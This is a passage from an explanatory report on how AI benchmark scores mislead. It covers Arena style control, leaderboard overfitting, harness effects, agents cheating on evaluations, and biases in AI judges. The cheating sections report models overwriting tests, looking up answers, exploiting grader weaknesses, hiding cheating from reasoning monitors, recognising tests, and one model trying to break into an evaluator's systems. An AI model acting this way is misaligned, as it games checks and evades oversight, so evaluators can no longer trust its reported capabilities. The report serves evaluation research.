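β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters give it. For length, z depends on the difference in tokens (words or parts of words) divided by their sum. This ratio is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The other measures count headings, bold text and lists. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes those wins largely to length and lowers the model's β.

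After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered most, with a weight about eight times that for headings in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emotional tone and emoji to the controls. The experimental Maverick was among the models that fell under these controls.

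Style control can correct only for features that someone has measured. It misses flattery in a plain paragraph and confident wrong answers that the voter can't check. Arena is still finding new biases. In May 2026 it started counting votes from battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat, and it had to correct for voters favoring the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the earlier replies.

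The method may also correct too much. Some answers are longer because they explain their reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use observational data to distinguish this from padding. They hoped to run randomised trials, which could at least test whether voters prefer a longer version of the same answer.

### How a score leaks the answers

Benchmarks with fixed questions have a further problem, because a developer can use each score to decide what to try next. If a developer fixes k models in advance and tests them on n questions, the chance that a particular score is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than t is at most k times that bound. To keep this chance small, t only needs to grow in proportion to √(log k / n), as in the ImageNet example.

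This argument fails when the developer uses earlier scores to build later models, because the models then depend on the same questions used to test them. In an extreme case, someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best is about 51.6%. The person can do better by reversing all the answers on each sheet that scored below 50%, then choosing the most common answer to each question across all the sheets. After the reversals, each sheet is right about 50.4% of the time on average, and the majority answer is right about 60% of the time.

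On new questions, this person would again get 50%. The 10 extra points come entirely from the feedback, and for attacks like this the excess grows roughly as √(k/n). Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker never read any of them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less about the test answers. It displays a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if that score beats the team's best so far by more than the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 3 points, the person with the random sheets would see the displayed score change once or twice at most, and so would not learn which sheets to reverse.

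The number of visible improvements is limited, because a score can't climb by 3 points more than 33 times. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error of the best displayed score is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so it again depends on k only through a logarithm. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and the margin hides small but real improvements. The guarantee also weakens if a team opens extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

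The Ladder works only if the organiser controls the grading. When the answers are public, a developer can run the benchmark a thousand times in-house and see every exact score. Few developers would do anything as blatant as the random-sheet attack, and the ranking of models on ImageNet held up through years of reuse. But a team that keeps whichever training change raises a benchmark score by half a point uses the same kind of feedback as that attack, usually without recording how many times.

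### One model, two scores

The choice of harness can matter far more than luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, released on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

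| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best score from six effort settings. The choice of setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, but it changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

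ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The 99.9% indicates what Astra can do with the memory features its maker built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get from a product with those features. A buyer choosing between two such products would want each model tested with its own maker's features, and the Standard harness doesn't provide that. Neither figure measures how well Astra handles open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

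Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation greatly improved its results, so 7.8% probably understates what Sol could do with the same help.

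Other harnesses may raise scores by as much. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company's claim is unverified and may involve a different set of games. If the result holds on the official set, much of the difference between models' scores on the Standard leaderboard reflects how well they manage with little memory.

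### What a comparable report discloses

To compare two scores, readers need to know which exact model produced each one and whether customers can get it. They also need to know the harness, including its prompts, tools and memory, as well as the effort setting and the limits on time and money. Each score should come with the number of questions or votes behind it, its uncertainty and the version of the benchmark. A developer that had access to the test's questions or votes should say so.

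Reports of benchmark scores probably most often omit how many versions, runs and settings the developer tried and how it chose among them. Without this information, a reader can't tell a typical result from the best of 27. Readers mostly don't need it if the developer runs a fresh test of the chosen version and leaves the earlier results out of the published score. For public benchmarks, outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's count. Arena hosts providers' private tests, so it could show next to each rating how many versions the provider tested there.

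## Agents that raise the score without doing the task

A score can be misleading even if the developer discloses every version, run and setting, because the model may have cheated during the test. *Cheating* means raising a score in a way that violates the task's rules or clear purpose. When the score is a training reward, developers call this reward hacking.

An agent, meaning a model that works through tools such as a command line or a web browser, can often influence how a grader marks its work, which a model answering multiple-choice questions can't do. In PatchTest, an agent might search the web for the official repair or edit the files that check its work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that being able to run code gives agents many new, unintended ways to complete a task.

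The earlier formula for a score, s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f, treats the false-pass rate f as a property of the grader. With agents, f also depends on how good they are at finding the grader's weaknesses. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks and the grader never rejects a correct solution. If f rises from 10% to 40%, the score rises from 55% to 70%, although the agent solves no more tasks than before.

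### Four ways to pass

An agent can *look up the answer*, either online or in files left on the test machine. Unlike contamination, which happens in training, a lookup happens during the test, so it can affect tasks that are newer than the model. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a solution in a configuration file accidentally included with the task.

An agent can also satisfy the grader without solving the problem, for example by adding special handling for the tested cases. The grader then runs as intended but checks too little to detect this.

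An agent *alters the grader* when it changes the tests, the scoring code or the recorded result. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them and pass every test.

Sometimes the help comes from the harness. Suppose a developer's harness for PatchTest gives the model notes on each project, and the notes for one bug identify the faulty line. The model has only read what it was given, and the developer may have forgotten about the notes, but passing that task no longer measures the model's skill at finding bugs. An auditor would have to read the harness as well as the *transcript*, the full record of what an agent wrote and did during a task.

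### How often agents cheat

Hamin and Edelman report that in late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for successful cheating, and people then confirmed each case. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, agents succeeded by finding flags or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw. Some agents instead produced the required effect on a server without using that flaw.

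These averages hide differences between models. All five cases of gaming the tests on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1%. The four successful lookups on Cybench came from GPT-5 and o3.

Failed attempts were far more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing Cybench flags. All of them guessed at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts at the tasks. None of the guesses was right. The cheating rate therefore depends heavily on whether a guess counts as cheating.

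In the Meerkat study, published in April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues audited transcripts from several benchmarks. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), they found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, by searching for published solutions or overwriting tests. This rate is not directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, because CAISI divided by all runs and Meerkat only by successful ones. If agents had succeeded in a quarter of CAISI's runs, its 0.3% would be 1.2% of successful runs. The two studies may also have covered different models. *Every Model Cheats* uses a broader count, which includes failed attempts and any search that names the challenge or the competition it came from.

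The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also counted attempts. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, in order to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. An AI monitor read the transcripts of five models on hacking tasks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the number of runs as 475 per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

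| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suggests that training methods matter a good deal.

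Many attempts to cheat fail, so a rate of 12.6% doesn't mean that 12.6% of a model's successes are false. AISI also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating.

### What an agent could score by cheating alone

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of how high an agent could score by cheating alone. They built a program that found and exploited weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the program solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

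A summary on daily.dev lists seven weaknesses that the benchmarks had in common, including graders that share a working environment with the agent, answers that are included with the test, careless text matching, and AI judges that read the agent's output with no protection against instructions hidden in it. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here's What Still Holds Up* reports that FieldWorkArena's grader never compared the answers to its 890 tasks with the correct ones.

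The researchers built their program to cheat, whereas commercial models mostly try to do the task, so the audit doesn't show that any published score is false. Meerkat's 3.4% is a better guide to what happens in practice. But the Berkeley scores show that these benchmarks had almost no protection against cheating. Their results therefore depended on agents not looking for the weaknesses, and training that rewards high scores gives agents an incentive to look for them.

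### One model, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the way evaluators count cheating. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

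METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. For example, the model obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules. The second column of this table applies each rule to an invented task that a model attempted ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheated passes.

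| Cheated runs count as | Success rate on the invented task | METR's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| failures | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (discarded) | 67% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | 80% | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheated runs as failures. This may underestimate a model's ability, because a model may cheat on tasks it could have done honestly. The rule is easier to defend when the score is used to measure how often the model did the work it was asked to do.

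If METR discards the cheated runs, it assumes that the model would have succeeded on them about as often as on the rest. That is unlikely if models cheat most when honest work is hard, because the model would then have failed most of the discarded runs. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

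Counting the cheated runs as successes assumes that the model could have passed honestly, or that a cheated pass is worth as much as a real one. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for a customer who needs working software. The resulting figure of 270 hours is also an extrapolation, because it is far longer than any task in the test.

METR's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest because success tends to fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. Crediting it with 20 extra points at every length then quadruples the time horizon, because its success rate falls to 50% two doublings later.

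METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its best rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would have avoided the choice between the rules, but evaluators often have little time before a release.

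### Two measures of cheating

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety designed to directly measure agents' tendency to cheat. Most of its tasks give agents a difficult assignment and include a planted clue that leads to a forbidden aid. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to locate photographs from what they show, and the metadata points to a file with the reference coordinates. The benchmark counts trying to read the file as cheating, but not merely noticing the clue.

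The benchmark has ten equally weighted categories. The sycophancy category measures how far a model shifts a forecast towards the user's opinion, and the other nine record whether the agent tried to cheat. Overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories but 62% in mathematical research, where the temptation to cheat was a finished proof. That category accounts for more than half of its total, so its overall score is a poor guide to how it behaves in any particular kind of work.

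In several CheatBench tasks, honest work can't succeed. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces, and every valid entry in a drawing competition stays in sixth place. The benchmark therefore comes close to measuring how often an agent cheats when honest work keeps failing and a shortcut is available. If those conditions arose in one ordinary job in 100, a cheating rate of 11% would mean about one cheated job in 900.

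Agents also cheat on realistic tasks. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* criticises tests that rely on contradictory tasks, and reports that models exploited the grading in GSO, a benchmark where they have to make code run faster.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On CheatBench, Grok's rate was 78% and Gemini's was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. One positive result in 25 would already be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or given partial scores.

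Opus 5.5 had a far lower rate than the other two models on both tests, but the tests rank those two in opposite orders. Opus 5.5's own rates, 11% and 4.1%, could differ because the tests count different things. CheatBench often counts failed attempts, while iAfrica describes reward hacking on the tracker as exploiting loopholes to score well without genuinely completing the task. The scenarios may also differ in how tempting the shortcuts are and how clearly the prompts rule them out. The difference therefore doesn't show that either test is wrong, or that Opus 5.5 became more honest between the two tests.

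Small changes in a prompt can easily produce a gap of that size. Phan and colleagues added one sentence to the prompts and ran four of the models again:

| Sentence added | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

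The cheating rate also depends on the harness. Muse Spark's average rate, excluding sycophancy, was 41.6% in the harness from its developer, Meta, and 96.6% in a general one. Like a capability score, a cheating rate applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and harness.

### Can a cheating rate become a target?

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. Such a race would push developers to lower their models' cheating rates. A developer could do this by training a model to work honestly, which is what customers want. But the rate would also fall if the model learned to avoid the shortcuts in public tests, to recognise when it is being tested, or to cheat in ways that graders miss. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

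The lowest score on Gray Swan's tracker deserves some suspicion. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

This doesn't prove that the 0.8% is misleading. On CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest, so awareness does not seem to make agents behave better. However, the 62.3% figure would include any agents that recognised the test but didn't say so.

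METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. A fall in the cheating rate could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. To check, evaluators could write new scenarios after the model's training has ended, with kinds of shortcut that no public test includes. A rate that stayed low on those would be much better evidence of honesty.

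### When a shortcut is legitimate

Many of these shortcuts may be ordinary problem solving under unclear rules. A programmer who finds an existing fix online saves their employer time. In a hacking test, getting in by an unplanned route is arguably the skill being tested, since an attacker who wants to take down a server will use any flaw that works.

A chess experiment gives this argument some support. In a test by the blogger Dean Valentine, agents played chess on a machine where they could also reach a chess engine. The prompt described the task as a test of their ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues rewrote that sentence to refer to "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine then fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only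 20 games, but the first drop is too large to be chance.

Misunderstanding can't explain every case, though. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next step. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. In CheatBench's arithmetic interviews, the prompt forbids computing with code, but six of nine agents still cheated every time. Some of them may only have read a leftover answer file, which the prompt doesn't mention. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced the cheating rate of GPT-6 Astra, one of the six, to 5%. The model seems to have been able to tell what the rules excluded but didn't always act on it.

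CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for whether a score is valid. If a test was supposed to measure whether an agent could find a bug by itself, an agent that used a search gets too high a score, even if it had good reason to think the search was allowed. Comparing its score with those of other models is also unfair to the ones that kept to the spirit of the task. Whether the agent understood the rules matters more to someone deciding whether to trust it with real work, since clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding.

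### Isolated graders, explicit rules and reviewed transcripts

Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach prevents some cheating. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so in CAISI's transcripts, every attempt to edit them failed. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell when the benchmark's developers closed two loopholes. Restricting internet access also helps stop agents from looking up answers. CAISI cites a finding by Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. But agents may need the internet for legitimate purposes, such as installing software.

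Isolation has to hold even when an agent actively tries to break it. AISI once set a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker defences. Better tests are still needed when a checker covers too little of the task, because even perfect isolation doesn't fix that.

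Explicit rules are easy to add, and CheatBench suggests that they can greatly reduce cheating in some models. They suit a test of capability, where the evaluator only wants to know what the agent can do by permitted means. In a test of honesty, they can hide an agent's tendency to cheat, because few customers list every forbidden shortcut. Rules also need precise wording. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that models now follow instructions "almost to a fault", and that smarter ones may find new ways around them.

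Reviewers still have to read the transcripts to see what an agent did, because questioning the model and reading its written reasoning are not enough to identify cheating. When asked, the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AI tools can search far more transcripts than people can, but they also make mistakes, so both CAISI and AISI combine them with human review.

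CAISI also wants each benchmark to state which tools and sources agents may use, so that different evaluators apply the same limits. When a review finds cheating, evaluators can follow METR's example and publish the result under each rule, with the number of runs affected.

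## AI judges of model output

A program can check whether a bug is gone, but not whether an explanation is clear or a business plan is sensible. Evaluators increasingly use AI models to judge such outputs, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". An AI judge sometimes passes bad work and fails good work. Its mistakes may also resemble those of the models it grades, and developers can use the same judge to build a system that it later grades.

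### From output to verdict

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge as a function that turns an output x and a context C into a verdict:

ŷ = J(x, C).

The context is everything else in the prompt, such as the task, the marking instructions and sometimes a correct answer. It can make a large difference to how hard the judging is. For example, a judge that has the answer to a maths problem only has to compare two results instead of solving the problem itself.

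The PatchTest group asked its judge to rate the readability of each repair with a single score from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that such scores may miss subtle differences between models and are likely to shift if someone replaces the judge.

The group could instead show the judge two repairs of the same bug and ask which is better. Pairwise choices tend to be more stable, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 190 pairs for twenty models to 780 for forty. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline avoids this, though the result then depends on which baseline is used.

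A third option is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions such as whether each function's name describes what it does. People can check the answers more easily than a score such as 7 out of 10, but a rubric covers only what its writer thought of.

The group then combines the verdicts into a benchmark score. It can average single scores, or convert pairwise choices into a win rate or a Bradley-Terry rating like Arena's. With rubrics, the benchmark score can depend as much on the counting rule as on the verdicts. If a model's repairs meet each of five requirements 90% of the time, independently, the model scores 90% when the group averages the requirements, but 59% when a repair has to meet all five.

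### Cost and consistency

AI judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. A person who needed ten minutes per judgment would take almost 17,000 hours. Developers also want to evaluate a model repeatedly during training, and few could assemble a panel of experts every day.

Human evaluation is hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, considers it the best method for open-ended tasks. But a second group of experts would give somewhat different numbers, and the original experts may not be available when a new model comes out. An AI judge can apply the same instructions a year later if it still exists. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies may update or retire a model without notice. A judge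 with downloadable weights avoids this problem.

Affordable human judges are not always better than language models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), both crowdworkers and language models had difficulty picking out the rare poor texts, but the models did better overall.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's answers. Judge A passes every answer, which makes it useless, but it agrees with people 90% of the time. Judge B passes 95% of the answers people accept and catches 45% of the ones they reject, so it also agrees with them 90% of the time.

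Chance-corrected agreement separates the two. The most common version is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge kept the same pass rate but its verdicts were unrelated to people's. For Judge A it is 90%, so κ is 0. Judge B passes 91% of the answers, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.09, or 82.8%, and its κ is 0.42.

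Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes raise or lower the score. When the true score is 90%, Judge B reports 91% because its mistakes almost cancel, while Judge A reports 100% because its mistakes all raise the score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge's agreement rate is r, the score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, a judge with 90% agreement can reliably order two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so ordering them reliably would take about 99% agreement. This worst case is pessimistic, because the ranking stays correct if the judge shifts every model's score by the same amount.

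But the judge's error often differs between models. Dorner and colleagues ranked the top ten models on the knowledge test MMLU, using the answers of Llama 3 70B in place of the answer key. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking was very different from the correct one. The cause is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions, where a model that answers correctly loses the point whenever the judge is wrong. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, they differ only on the questions it gets wrong. Each additional correct answer then lowers a model's score by a point, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

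A judge can also rank systems correctly while giving poor verdicts on individual texts. Dietz and colleagues cite Mehri and Eskenazi's (2020) study of automatic measures of dialogue quality, in which agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 even where the ranking of systems was perfect. A correct ranking may be enough for a leaderboard, but a developer who uses individual verdicts to choose training texts needs those verdicts to be right.

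### Order, length and style

In pairwise tests, judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists this among judges' systematic errors. An evaluator can measure it by running every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and counting how often the judge picks the same position instead of the same answer.

Suppose a new model should win 60% of its comparisons, but in 30% of cases the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The new model then wins 72% if its answers always come first and 42% if they always come second. Evaluators usually correct for this by running both orders and counting a split decision as a tie, worth half a win for each model. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it gives the new model a score of 57%, which understates its lead. Order probably matters most when two answers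 are almost equally good, which is also when evaluators most need the judge.

Dorner and colleagues cite studies in which judges preferred longer answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality. An evaluator can test for this by rewriting answers at twice the length or as lists, without adding content. The size of the effect will depend on the judge's instructions and the kind of answer, so it is worth testing each new judge. The usual correction is a style control like Arena's, which can also penalise useful detail. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, has a length-controlled version.

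People can also use style to manipulate AI judges. Dietz and colleagues describe AI judges that rated irrelevant search results as relevant because someone had stuffed the documents with words from the query.

These biases have not disappeared as models improved. *EuroExec* tried one frontier model as a judge in 2026 and found that the model behaved as the earlier literature describes. Correcting the biases one at a time is unlikely to be enough, because nobody has a complete list of them. An evaluator also needs to compare a sample of verdicts with human ones, which reveals the total error whatever its causes.

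### Judges and similar models

Judges tend to rate their own outputs more highly than people do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a judge from another company isn't enough to prevent this.

The study tested 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, asking each question in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Nine AI judges decided, without an answer key, whether each free-text answer was right. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's true accuracy and showed how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

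One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple-choice, Qwen2.5-7B had got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge therefore overrated both models, and it overrated Qwen2.5-7B by enough to rank it above the more accurate Llama model.

The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since a more accurate model deserves a higher score and is also more likely to resemble a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without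 also changing its ability.

A plausible mechanism is that the judge and the model it grades make the same errors. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it may mark a shared error as correct. This can happen even if the judge does not prefer familiar writing, and hiding which model wrote an answer would not prevent it.

Judges may also favor familiar writing. Dietz and colleagues suggest that judges in effect reward text they would have been likely to produce. If so, AI-written text in general may have an advantage over human writing, because companies train their models on much of the same material. An evaluator could check by giving the judge pairs of human and AI texts that people consider equally good. If the AI texts win far more than half the time, the judge is unsuitable for comparing human writing with AI writing, though it might still compare two models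 fairly.

The usual remedy for favouritism is to exclude any judge related to the system being graded. This works less well if unrelated models make the same mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found signs that they increasingly do. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band.

This comparison needed a correction for chance too. If their errors are unrelated, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models that are each right half the time. After this correction, the researchers still found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not apply to current ones.

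### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

If one judge is unreliable, an evaluator may ask five and take a majority vote. If each judge is wrong on 20% of outputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%.

Now suppose all five judges share a blind spot that makes them wrong together on 15% of outputs, and their other errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong on 20% of outputs, but the majority is wrong on about 15.2%. Adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 15%.

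The same thing happens when an evaluator averages scores. If the errors of n judges have equal variance and each pair has correlation c, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8, and a thousand are worth just under two.

A panel can still help, since Li, Wu and colleagues found that panels identified poor texts better than a single model did. Panels of cheap models agreed less with the developers' judgments than panels of frontier models did, so several weak judges may not make up for a lack of good ones. Before paying for a larger panel, an evaluator can check how often its members are wrong about the same outputs. This requires some human verdicts, because agreement between judges doesn't show whether they are right.

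### When the judge helps build the system

Developers also use judges' verdicts as training rewards, as filters for training data, and as components of finished products. The judge may then grade a system it helped build.

Dietz and colleagues simulated this with data from TREC RAG 2024, a competition between search systems. Human assessors and an AI judge called Umbrela had both graded the documents' relevance. The researchers re-sorted each submitted system's results by Umbrela's grades, as a developer with access to the judge might do. They then scored the 60 best systems before and after the re-sorting, using both Umbrela's grades and the human ones.

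Before the re-sorting, Umbrela's grades and the human grades differed on which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs. Afterwards they differed in 18% of pairs, and in about 28% of pairs among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades, which suggests almost no room for improvement, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human grades.

The human grades also showed that the re-sorting had improved the search results. Using a judge inside a product can therefore improve the product, and Dietz and colleagues encourage developers to do it. But Umbrela's grades no longer showed how large the gains were or who had made the most progress.

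The simulation is close to a worst case, because every system used exactly the grades that later determined its score. A real developer would more likely have a similar judge than an identical one. The re-sorting also made the systems more alike, which would make them harder to rank even for an independent judge. Still, one system that actually contained an AI judge scored 0.81 when Umbrela graded it and 0.63 when people did.

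The University of New Hampshire paper *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this could spread through a whole field. Researchers compare a judge's ratings with people's and find that they agree. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it helps, and the leaderboard increasingly measures how closely each system imitates the judge. The original comparison was sound, but it covered only systems built before the judge became popular.

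Panels and varied prompts don't solve this, since a developer can build the same panel into the system. The post's claim that human judgment is the one thing that can't be built in is too strong, because reward models are trained to predict human judgment, and Dietz and colleagues themselves warn that a language model can sometimes guess what human assessors wrote. But no developer can build in people's verdicts on outputs that don't exist yet, so the post's advice to collect fresh human labels on current submissions in every round is sound. The people labeling should not see the AI judge's verdict first, because assessors who do are more likely to agree with it, even when it is wrong.

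### Correcting the score

Human labels can also be used to correct a judge's score. The formula comes from medical testing, where doctors have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let p be the true pass rate, the share of outputs that people would accept. The judge's *sensitivity* s is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* t is the share of bad outputs that it fails, so its false-pass rate is 1 − t. The judge then reports a pass rate of

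q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p).

This is the earlier formula for a faulty answer key with different letters. Solving it for p gives the correction:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

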